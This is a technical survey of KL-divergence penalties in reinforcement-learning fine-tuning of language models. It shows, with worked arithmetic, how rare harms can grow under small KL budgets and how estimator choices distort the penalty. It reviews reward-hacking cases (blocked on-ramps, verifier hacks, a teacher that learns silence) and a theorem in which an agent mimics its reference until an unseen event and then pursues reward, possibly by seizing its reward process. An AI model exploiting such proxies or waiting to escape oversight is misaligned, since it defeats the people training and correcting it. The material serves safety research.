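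Researchers could test the surrogate by comparing its predicted cost for each update with the cost measured in the next batch, a comparison missing from the Safety Gym experiments. For common harms, recording both numbers over a few hundred updates would show whether the surrogate tends to underestimate cost and whether the error grows with response length. For harms too rare to appear in a batch, researchers would also need prompts chosen to provoke them.

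## What a KL penalty limits and what it leaves open

Trust regions and clipping limit how far a single update can move a policy, but hundreds of small updates can still move it a long way. Language model training usually limits the total distance with a KL penalty toward the reference policy, which is the frozen earlier model. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the penalty is meant to mitigate drift away from natural language, forgetting of earlier skills and over-optimization of the reward. How much it protects against one particular harmful behavior is a separate question that can largely be answered with simple arithmetic.

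### The objective and its optimum

With a KL penalty, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $y$ is a whole response and $\beta$ is the price, in reward, of one nat of divergence. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the policy that maximizes this exactly:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

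where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum is a reweighted version of the reference policy. If one response earns $\Delta$ more reward than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$.

Suppose the reference policy produces a harmful response once in a million outputs, and that response earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, and the harmful response's probability rises to 2.2 percent. With $\beta=0.05$ it rises to 99.8 percent. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used $\beta=0.001$. With that value the factor is $e^{1000}$, and the penalty offers no protection in this example.

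The strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward doesn't depend on the coefficient $\beta$ alone. GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 0.1 has the same effect as cutting $\beta$ to a tenth of its value.

A KL penalty with a fixed coefficient $\beta$ subtracts $\beta$ from the reward for each nat of divergence from the reference policy, but it doesn't fix how far away the optimal policy ends up. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the optimum is 0.69 nats away if the reference policy is right half the time, and 6.4 nats away if it is right once in a thousand tries. A fixed budget requires the KL divergence to stay below some number $B$, whatever the reward. For a given reward, some value of $\beta$ leads to the same optimum as a given budget, but that value changes with the reward.

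A KL penalty does imply a loose limit on divergence from the reference policy. The reference policy has zero penalty, so the optimal policy must gain at least enough reward over it to offset its own penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's divergence is therefore at most $1/\beta$, which is 10 nats for $\beta=0.1$ and 1,000 nats for $\beta=0.001$. Moya, Thornley and Lin prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) that this limit holds throughout training if training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient.

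### What a budget allows for one rare event

To see what a budget guarantees about one kind of harm, sort all outputs into two classes, harmful and harmless. Merging outputs into classes can't increase the KL divergence. So if the reference policy does harm with probability $q$ and the new policy with probability $p$, a budget of $B$ nats implies

$$p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le B.$$

The largest $p$ that satisfies this is the ceiling on the harm rate.

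| KL budget for a whole output (nats) | Ceiling if the reference rate is one in a million | Ceiling if it is one in a billion | Largest rise that Pinsker's inequality allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 22 points |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% | 71 points |
| 10 | 76% | 52% | no limit |

For each ceiling, there is a policy that reaches it exactly by raising the probability of harmful outputs to that level and scaling down the probabilities of all other outputs by a common factor. The optimal policy in the earlier example, where only the harmful response earned a reward, was of this kind.

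Making the harm a thousand times rarer under the reference policy lowers the ceiling on its rate only from 9.5 to 5.9 percent with a budget of 1 nat, because $q$ enters through its logarithm. A budget above 13.8 nats allows a policy to turn a one-in-a-million behavior into one that occurs every time. To guarantee that the rate rises no more than tenfold, the budget would have to be at most 0.000014 nats.

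Still, the two-class calculation gives a much tighter bound than Pinsker's inequality for rare harms. If a harm starts at a probability of one in a million, a KL budget of 0.08 nats limits the rise to one percentage point. To guarantee the same limit with Pinsker's inequality, the budget would have to be about 400 times smaller.

A policy can also lose a safeguard with only a small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the reference policy adds a warning to 10 percent of its outputs, the divergence of a policy that never adds one can be as little as 0.105 nats.

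### KL values in real training runs

*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports the KL divergence from the reference policy for language models that reuse the same layers several times. In a successful run on grade-school mathematics problems, the divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084. If 0.084 nats is the total for a whole response, a one-in-a-million behavior could reach a probability of about 1 percent. If it is an average per token, the total over a 200-token answer would be about 17 nats, enough for the same behavior to reach 100 percent.

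A strict limit on KL divergence would allow little learning. In four other runs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the divergence stayed near 0.0002 nats and the policies hardly changed. *Closing the Loop* treats a persistently tiny divergence as a sign that a run is unlikely to produce any gain. Yet even a total divergence of 0.0002 nats would allow the rare behavior to become about sixty times as frequent.

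Longer responses make this worse. With a shift of roughly 2.8 nats, which Hu and colleagues' model made in about four updates, a probability of one in a million could rise as high as 24 percent.

These calculations show that the measured divergence rules out little, not that a harmful behavior did become more common in these runs. The divergence can still serve as a warning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failure called reference drift, in which the training reward rises steadily and the run looks like a success, while the divergence from the reference policy keeps climbing and scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300.

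### Size without direction

The penalty depends on how much a policy's behavior changes, not on whether the change is for better or worse. Moya and colleagues make this precise for training with a verifier, a program that gives a reward of 1 to the responses it accepts and 0 to the rest. They assume the verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Pinsker's inequality limits how far the hack rate can move from the reference policy's, but the rate can still rise or fall.

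Their proof that the penalty can't guarantee more than this relabels every accepted correct response as a hack and every hack as correct. The verifier's rewards and the reference policy stay the same, so training with the penalty does too. But an update that made hacks rarer under the old labels makes correct responses rarer under the new ones. A method that uses only the verifier's rewards and the reference policy therefore can't guarantee fewer hacks without fewer correct responses.

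This is a worst case over all possible labels, and Moya and colleagues accept that a penalty may work well on particular tasks. A good reference policy helps, for instance, because correct responses and hacks earn the same reward. On any one prompt, the exact optimum therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and keeps the ratio they had under the reference policy.

Real training may not end at that optimum, because all responses share the network's weights. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. The model first learned from equal numbers of correct responses and hacks. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent of responses were correct. The reward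 did not distinguish correct responses from hacks, but when a correction used the true labels of a quarter of the accepted responses, 95.2 percent of responses were correct.

A KL penalty can also undo an improvement by pulling the policy back toward the reference. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers to a question, one right and one wrong. The reference policy gives the right one 60 percent of the time, and training has raised this to 90 percent. Both answers earn the same reward, so only the penalty acts on the choice between them, and it pushes the policy back toward 60 percent.

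### What an average over prompts hides

The penalty in the training objective is an average over prompts, so a large change on rare prompts can add very little to it. Suppose the reference policy produces one harmful output in a million on every kind of prompt. The new policy always produces harmful outputs on one kind, which makes up a thousandth of the traffic, and is otherwise unchanged. The divergence is 13.8 nats on those prompts and 0.014 on average. The overall harm rate is 0.1 percent, below the 0.2 percent ceiling that 0.014 nats allows, but that ceiling doesn't protect people who send that kind of prompt.

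Changes also concentrate within a response, so a small total divergence can still include a large change at a single token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared 32-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. More than 83 percent of token positions showed almost no change in a model trained without a KL penalty, and over 98 percent showed almost no change in a model trained under tighter constraints. The few remaining positions accounted for most of the effect. When the team replaced a small share of the trained model's token choices with the original model's, accuracy fell back to the original level.

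### Similar actions can lead to different states

Small changes in each action can add up to a large change in the outcome. Suppose a controller moves a patient's blood glucose up or down by one unit at each of 1,000 steps, and nothing else affects it. The reference policy picks each direction with probability 0.5. A new policy picks "up" with probability 0.55, which is a KL divergence of 0.005 nats per step, half the usual trust-region radius. After 1,000 steps, glucose is on average 100 units higher than under the reference policy, which ends that high in fewer than one run in a thousand. The change is apparent from the divergence summed over all the steps, which is 5 nats, but not from the per-step average.

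*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a theory of reward hacking around this problem. A proxy is the reward that training uses in place of the true one. The paper calls it a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

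One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes under ordinary driving. The self-driving cars trained on the proxy learned to block highway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Much like a surrogate cost, the proxy was accurate near the reference policy but failed far from it.

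Their main theorem limits the damage using the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action. With $J$ as the average reward per step and $\sigma$ as a reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, a proxy $\tilde R$ for the true reward $R$ satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})}\right).$$

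The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1$ under the new policy. Suppose $r=0.9$ and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. At a chi-squared divergence of 2, the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.43 standard deviations. At about 5.3, it guarantees only that the true reward doesn't fall. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions alone can give such a guarantee.

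Chi-squared divergence limits rare events much more strictly than KL divergence because it grows in proportion to the probability ratio, whereas KL divergence grows with the ratio's logarithm. In the two-class calculation, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to about 0.1 percent under a chi-squared limit of 1, compared with 9.5 percent under a KL limit of 1 nat.

### Testing the state-visitation penalty

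Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on actions with penalties on occupancy in five settings. Besides traffic, they used a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns, and an insulin controller whose proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. The fourth setting was a language model trained on a small reward model, with a larger one standing in for the true reward. The fifth was a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty (higher is better).

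| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
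| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |

The ordinary action penalty prevented the disasters in the second row, but in the glucose and pandemic environments it did so by keeping the policy only about as good as the reference. Most of the gain on glucose came from measuring occupancy. The choice between KL and chi-squared hardly mattered there, but it mattered more in the grid world.

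However, a variant that penalized only the states visited, using chi-squared divergence, scored −2.18 on traffic, barely better than the reference policy and worse than either action penalty. Choosing the best coefficient also requires knowing the true reward, which is unknown in a real project. Occupancy measures can't be computed directly either, so the method trains a discriminator network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and derives the penalty from its output, which means that any error in the discriminator carries over into the penalty.

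When a chatbot answers one prompt with one response, the only state is the prompt, which the policy does not influence, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. They differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, because early actions change the agent's later inputs.

### Errors in estimating the penalty

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so the KL divergence is estimated from sampled ones during training. Let $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ be the probability ratio at a sampled token. The simplest estimate, K1, is $-\ln w$, which is correct on average but noisy. The popular K3 estimate, $w-1-\ln w$, is also correct on average, is never negative and is usually less noisy.

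An accurate estimate of the KL divergence can still produce the wrong gradient. The divergence depends on the network's weights both through the log-ratio of each response and through how often each response occurs. If the estimate goes directly into the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled text as fixed and misses the second dependence. With K1, the remaining gradient averages to exactly zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the penalty adds only noise, whatever the value of $\beta$.

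K3 in the loss does have an effect, but Tang and Munos show that its gradient is that of the reversed divergence, $D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, computed token by token. The reversed divergence limits rare harms much less tightly because it averages over the reference policy's outputs, which almost never include the harm. A limit of 0.1 nats allows a harm rate of 9.5 percent instead of 1.2, and 1 nat allows 63 percent instead of 9.5.

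Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with each combination. Adding the KL estimate to the reward rather than to the loss makes training account for how often each response occurs.

| Estimate and placement | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, best scores |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
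| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss (as in GRPO) | That of the reversed divergence, token by token | Stable, lower scores |

With $\beta=0.05$, using the K1 estimator in the reward beat using K3 in the loss. For one model, the average gain was 6 percent on mathematics tests and 19 percent on science questions outside the training subject. For the other, the gains were 16 and 4 percent. These test scores do not directly measure harm.

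K3 causes another problem when the policy gives a very low probability to a token that the reference policy favors. If the reference gives the token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001, K3's gradient has a weight of about 500, while the correct weight is the logarithm of 500, about 6.2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes noisy updates and unstable training to such weights, and corrects K3 by multiplying it by the token's importance ratio. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) keeps K3's value but uses the gradient of a third estimate, half the squared log-ratio, which has the correct gradient even though its value is biased.

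*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) reduces noise in the KL estimate with a Rao-Blackwellized estimator, which averages over every possible next token instead of using only the sampled one and adds negligible computation. But the contexts still come from sampled responses, so the estimate can miss rare harms, just as a surrogate cost can.

### Which training recipes keep the KL term

Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on the KL penalty, mostly for reasons of stability, test scores and computing resources. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, keeps a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. *What Broke & Why* recommends a coefficient of at least 0.001. Shah and colleagues found that 0.005 stabilized training on responses from older versions of the model, provided they used one of the two stable KL estimates.

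*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that without a KL term, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. The term had a coefficient of 0.04 and penalized distance from the policy that had generated the data. The result therefore supports limiting how far each round of updates moves the policy, but it is not evidence for or against penalizing distance from a fixed reference policy.

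Several training recipes omit the KL penalty. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, removes it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) leaves it out because the reference model and the model being trained did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the penalty in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero. The main runs in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of whether models disclose their own failures, also set it to zero. The DeepSeek team adjusts the penalty's strength by subject and found that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics.

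Huang and colleagues tested how strong the penalty has to be. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO until just before its test scores began to fall, then continued training with that best version as the reference policy. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. With rewards between 0 and 1, the exact optimum at that coefficient can make no response more than 2.7 times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

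When Huang and colleagues raised the KL coefficient, the divergence they penalized fell sharply, but the reversed divergence fell much less. They conclude that the policy was abandoning solution methods that the reference still used, which adds little to the penalized divergence. To counter this, they add a correct response from the reference policy to every group. Their explanation is incomplete because their main runs used the K3 estimator in the loss, where its gradient is that of the reversed divergence. One possible reason this gradient didn't help is that training computes it only in contexts the new policy still reaches.

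Other methods keep the penalty but apply it selectively. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) train image generators with a penalty on only the roughly 10 percent of samples that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. They argue that penalizing every sample slows learning and ties the model to a mediocre reference. Their method uses some information about direction, but it depends on the other reward models not sharing the training reward's flaw.

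GARDO also periodically resets the reference policy to a more recent one. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) combines such resets with a KL penalty to keep long training runs stable. By the formula for the optimum, training to convergence $i$ times with a reset after each stage gives the same policy as training to convergence once with $\beta$ divided by $i$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a smaller $\beta$ and found that resets did better in practice. It attributes this to the policy staying close to a region where the reward model had proved reliable.

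Resetting the reference policy seriously weakens a safety limit, because each reset starts a new KL budget from the current policy. With 1 nat per stage, a behavior with an initial probability of one in a million could reach 9.5 percent after the first stage, 68 percent after the second and 100 percent after the third. When the reference is meant to preserve the base model's abilities, *What Broke & Why* advises keeping the original fixed and raising $\beta$ or stopping earlier instead of resetting.

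## KL penalties when the reward or the reference policy is wrong

The usual argument for a KL penalty is that it keeps the policy near the reference policy, where the reward is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call this the penalty's main purpose in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In training on human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Those responses usually came from the reference policy or one like it, so the reward model should judge similar responses more accurately than unfamiliar ones.

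The KL penalty defense assumes that the reward's errors are small near the reference policy and that the reference policy is itself safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can exploit large reward errors with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy can stay close to an imitation of trustworthy people and still do things those people would never do. Both theorems concern idealized settings, so we need evidence from trained models to know how much these failures occur in practice.

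### How the true reward changes with KL divergence

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far the defense holds. Human judgments at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized a language model against each smaller model, and scored the results with the large one.

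The true reward rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, a pattern called over-optimization. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues modeled the resulting change in true reward as $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ (not the penalty coefficient) sets how soon the damage overtakes it. The true reward peaks at a KL divergence of $\alpha^2/(4\beta^2)$. They chose this formula from data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats.

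Gao and colleagues found that with a KL penalty, training settled at a smaller divergence, but the true reward at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. They compare the effect to early stopping and warn that it may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimization, so a divergence that is harmless for one method can be well past the point where true reward peaks for the other.

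The pattern has held up since. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines at higher KL divergence for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the measurement with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward, and asked how the safe divergence depends on the number of comparisons $M$ used to train the reward model. In their theory, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. A policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and stays within $K$ nats then gains at most

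$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise this limit and adds a risk of over-optimization. Because the logarithm grows slowly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, adds at most 6.2 nats to the useful budget.

In their experiments, the highest true reward grew about that slowly. A curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation for the smallest reward models, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in $M$. But a curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted sampled responses rather than training policies, so they did not test whether the same law holds for reinforcement learning.

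Over-optimization can also begin when the logged KL divergence is very small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the logged KL divergence rose from 0.0009 to 0.007 and the training reward also rose, but accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. That sample is small, but accuracy also fell in a before-and-after comparison on 320 questions, where training changed 141 answers from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The trained model wrote longer answers with more citations and more legal jargon. If the logged figure is an average per token, 0.007 adds up to about 2 nats over a 300-token answer, and over-optimization at that divergence is less surprising.

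No single KL threshold seems to work for every model. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true reward at almost the same divergence. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examines an objective that rewards randomness instead of closeness to a reference policy. Under that objective, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely at divergences where a smaller and a larger model from the same family did not collapse.

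### Heavy-tailed reward errors

All these curves are consistent with a safe region near the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that no such region exists if extreme rewards are common enough.

Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy earns a reward above $t$. The reward is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(t)$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$. Now build a new policy that raises this probability to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. It scales up every response above the threshold by one common factor and scales down all the others by another. The new policy earns more than $t$ with probability $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. As $t$ grows, the KL divergence is at most about

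$$\frac ct\,\ln\frac1{\bar F(t)}.$$

For a heavy tail and any positive $a$, $\ln(1/\bar F(t))$ is smaller than $at$ once $t$ is large enough, so the divergence is smaller than $ac$. For any constant $c$, however large, the divergence therefore goes to zero as $t$ grows, while the gain in reward stays at $c$ or more.

The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of a reward above $x$ is $1/x^3$, with a light one, where it is $e^{-x}$. In every row $c=10$. The average reward rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and 10 with the light one.

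| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain falls almost to zero as the policy aims for rarer and more extreme rewards. It stays near 10 nats with the light tail, however high the threshold is.

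The proxy reward can be written as true quality plus an error. Consider the case where the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can barely move when the KL divergence is close to zero. A policy of the kind just described therefore earns an enormous proxy reward but is almost no better than the reference policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

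The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow without limit, and true quality might then improve. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget, where making the reward errors more extreme does not increase the divergence, so they expect training to favor severe exploits over good responses. They base this judgment on a simple model and do not prove it.

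They also prove that if true quality and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true quality of the optimal policy grow without limit. This can fail if quality and error are not independent, even when both are light-tailed. Suppose the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only responses within one standard deviation of average quality have any error, and theirs is large. Almost all the highest proxy scores then go to those responses, so selecting harder for the proxy can't raise true quality above that range.

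### Tests on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues checked the tails of the reward distributions for two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

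Random samples reveal little about very rare rewards, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed to find prompts that break a model's safeguards. The best sequence scored about 1.9 above the average, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search found no sign of a heavy tail, but it can't rule one out because it covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

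If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails do not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that the errors depend on quality, meaning that responses that trigger large errors may also have features people dislike. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open reward models.

A simple reply to the theorem is to limit the reward for each response. If every response scores between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality caps the rise in the average reward at $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, so a divergence of 0.0003 nats can add at most about 0.012. Limiting only the average reward would let a policy earn nearly the maximum from a few extreme responses, and Kwa and colleagues argue that true quality would then stay at the reference level.

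Limiting rewards creates a problem of its own when large values are real. For example, a trading agent whose rewards are clipped loses any incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. Similarly, if the largest allowed safety cost is that of a minor accident, training penalizes a disaster no more than a minor accident. Limiting rewards also doesn't solve the rare-event problem, which arose with rewards no higher than 1.

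### When the reference policy is an imitation

A language model's reference policy usually imitates people, because it learned to predict text that people wrote. Cohen and colleagues ask whether a policy that stays close to an imitator also stays close to the people being imitated.

A new policy can have a small KL divergence to an imitator of trusted people and a large one to the people themselves, because KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, the rule that two things close to a third cannot be far from each other. Suppose trusted operators never skip a confirmation step, but their imitator skips it 1 percent of the time because its data cannot rule out skipping. The divergence from the operators to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. If a new policy copies the imitator exactly, its divergence to the imitator is zero, but its divergence to the operators is infinite because it sometimes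 does what they never do. Training an imitator makes the divergence from the trusted people to the imitator small, but this does not ensure that the divergence from a new policy to those people is small.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator considers every hypothesis about human behavior that a computer program can express, and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$. It then shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predict the data well. No computer can run this method, but it is a standard model of careful, open-minded prediction. The proof has five steps.

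1. Choose an event that has never happened and takes few bits to describe, such as the agent's trillionth action.
2. For each hypothesis about the trusted people, write a second version that agrees with it until the event and afterwards pursues the reward almost optimally.
3. The second version's program is only $\Delta$ bits longer, enough to describe the event, the reward, a search for a good policy and a target for how good it must be. Its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
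4. Since the event has never happened, both versions predicted all past behavior equally well, so the data cannot have changed the ratio of their weights.
5. When the event occurs, the reward-seeking versions together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. Switching to the near-optimal policy then costs at most $\Delta\ln2$, or about $0.69\Delta$ nats.

If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the agent can pursue reward for the rest of its existence with a total KL divergence of 69 nats from the imitator. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00007 nats per action. Until the event happens, the agent can behave exactly like the imitator, which uses none of its KL budget.

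More training data hardly helps, because some simple events will still not have occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make things worse, because under a limit on that distance only reward-optimal actions become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference policy assigns zero probability.

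The theorem matters for safety only if getting near-maximal reward would be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be, for instance if an agent could permanently secure the highest reward by taking control of the process that assigns it.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues then looked for similar behavior in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, which had learned only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and a small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was. Mixtral was also the teacher's reference policy. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

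A fixed KL penalty per token did not work in their setup. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never started learning. They instead built a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the policy network.

With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student then gave empty replies, which the classifier scored at a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to continued silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same behavior but could not fully establish it.

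When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the untrained teacher to the one trained with a 20-nat budget 88.7 percent of the time, and to the one trained with a 10-nat budget 84.7 percent of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation with the same total budget halved the average divergence per token, but silence became no less frequent with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget. The total divergence is therefore a better warning sign than the average per token.

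Cohen and colleagues argue that the trained teacher was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a pattern certain if the reference gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that the teacher keeps saying nothing in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. Their argument is plausible, but they did not count such conversations in the training data, where blank turns may be fairly common for other reasons.

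The experiment supports part of the theory, namely that a policy can use a modest KL budget to push an imitator into a simple, unhelpful pattern that the imitator then sustains by itself. It does not show an agent waiting for an unprecedented event, and Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator. It also does not confirm that near-optimal policies are simple in general. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

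### An imitator that asks for help

They propose replacing the reference policy with a pessimistic imitator, which keeps the hypotheses that still have substantial weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the operators confirm 90 percent of the time and skip 10 percent under one hypothesis, and confirm 70 percent and skip 30 percent under another, the imitator confirms with probability 0.7 and skips with probability 0.1. In the remaining 20 percent of cases, it asks a person what to do.

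If the true description of the trusted people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the trusted people, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The imitator gives zero probability to actions they would never take, so no policy within a finite budget can take those actions either. The designer can set the threshold for staying in the set so that the true description remains there with probability as close to 1 as desired. The probability that the imitator asks for help also tends to zero, because the sum of its cube over time is finite.

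These proofs cover a method that nobody can run. A practical version might use several networks in place of the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. The method also needs people available to answer, and it keeps a system from doing useful things that no person would do.

### Pessimistic reward models

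Other replies leave the reference policy alone and correct the reward. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train the reward model against a policy that tries to exploit it:

$$\min_r\max_\pi\ \big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\beta\,\mathcal L(r).$$

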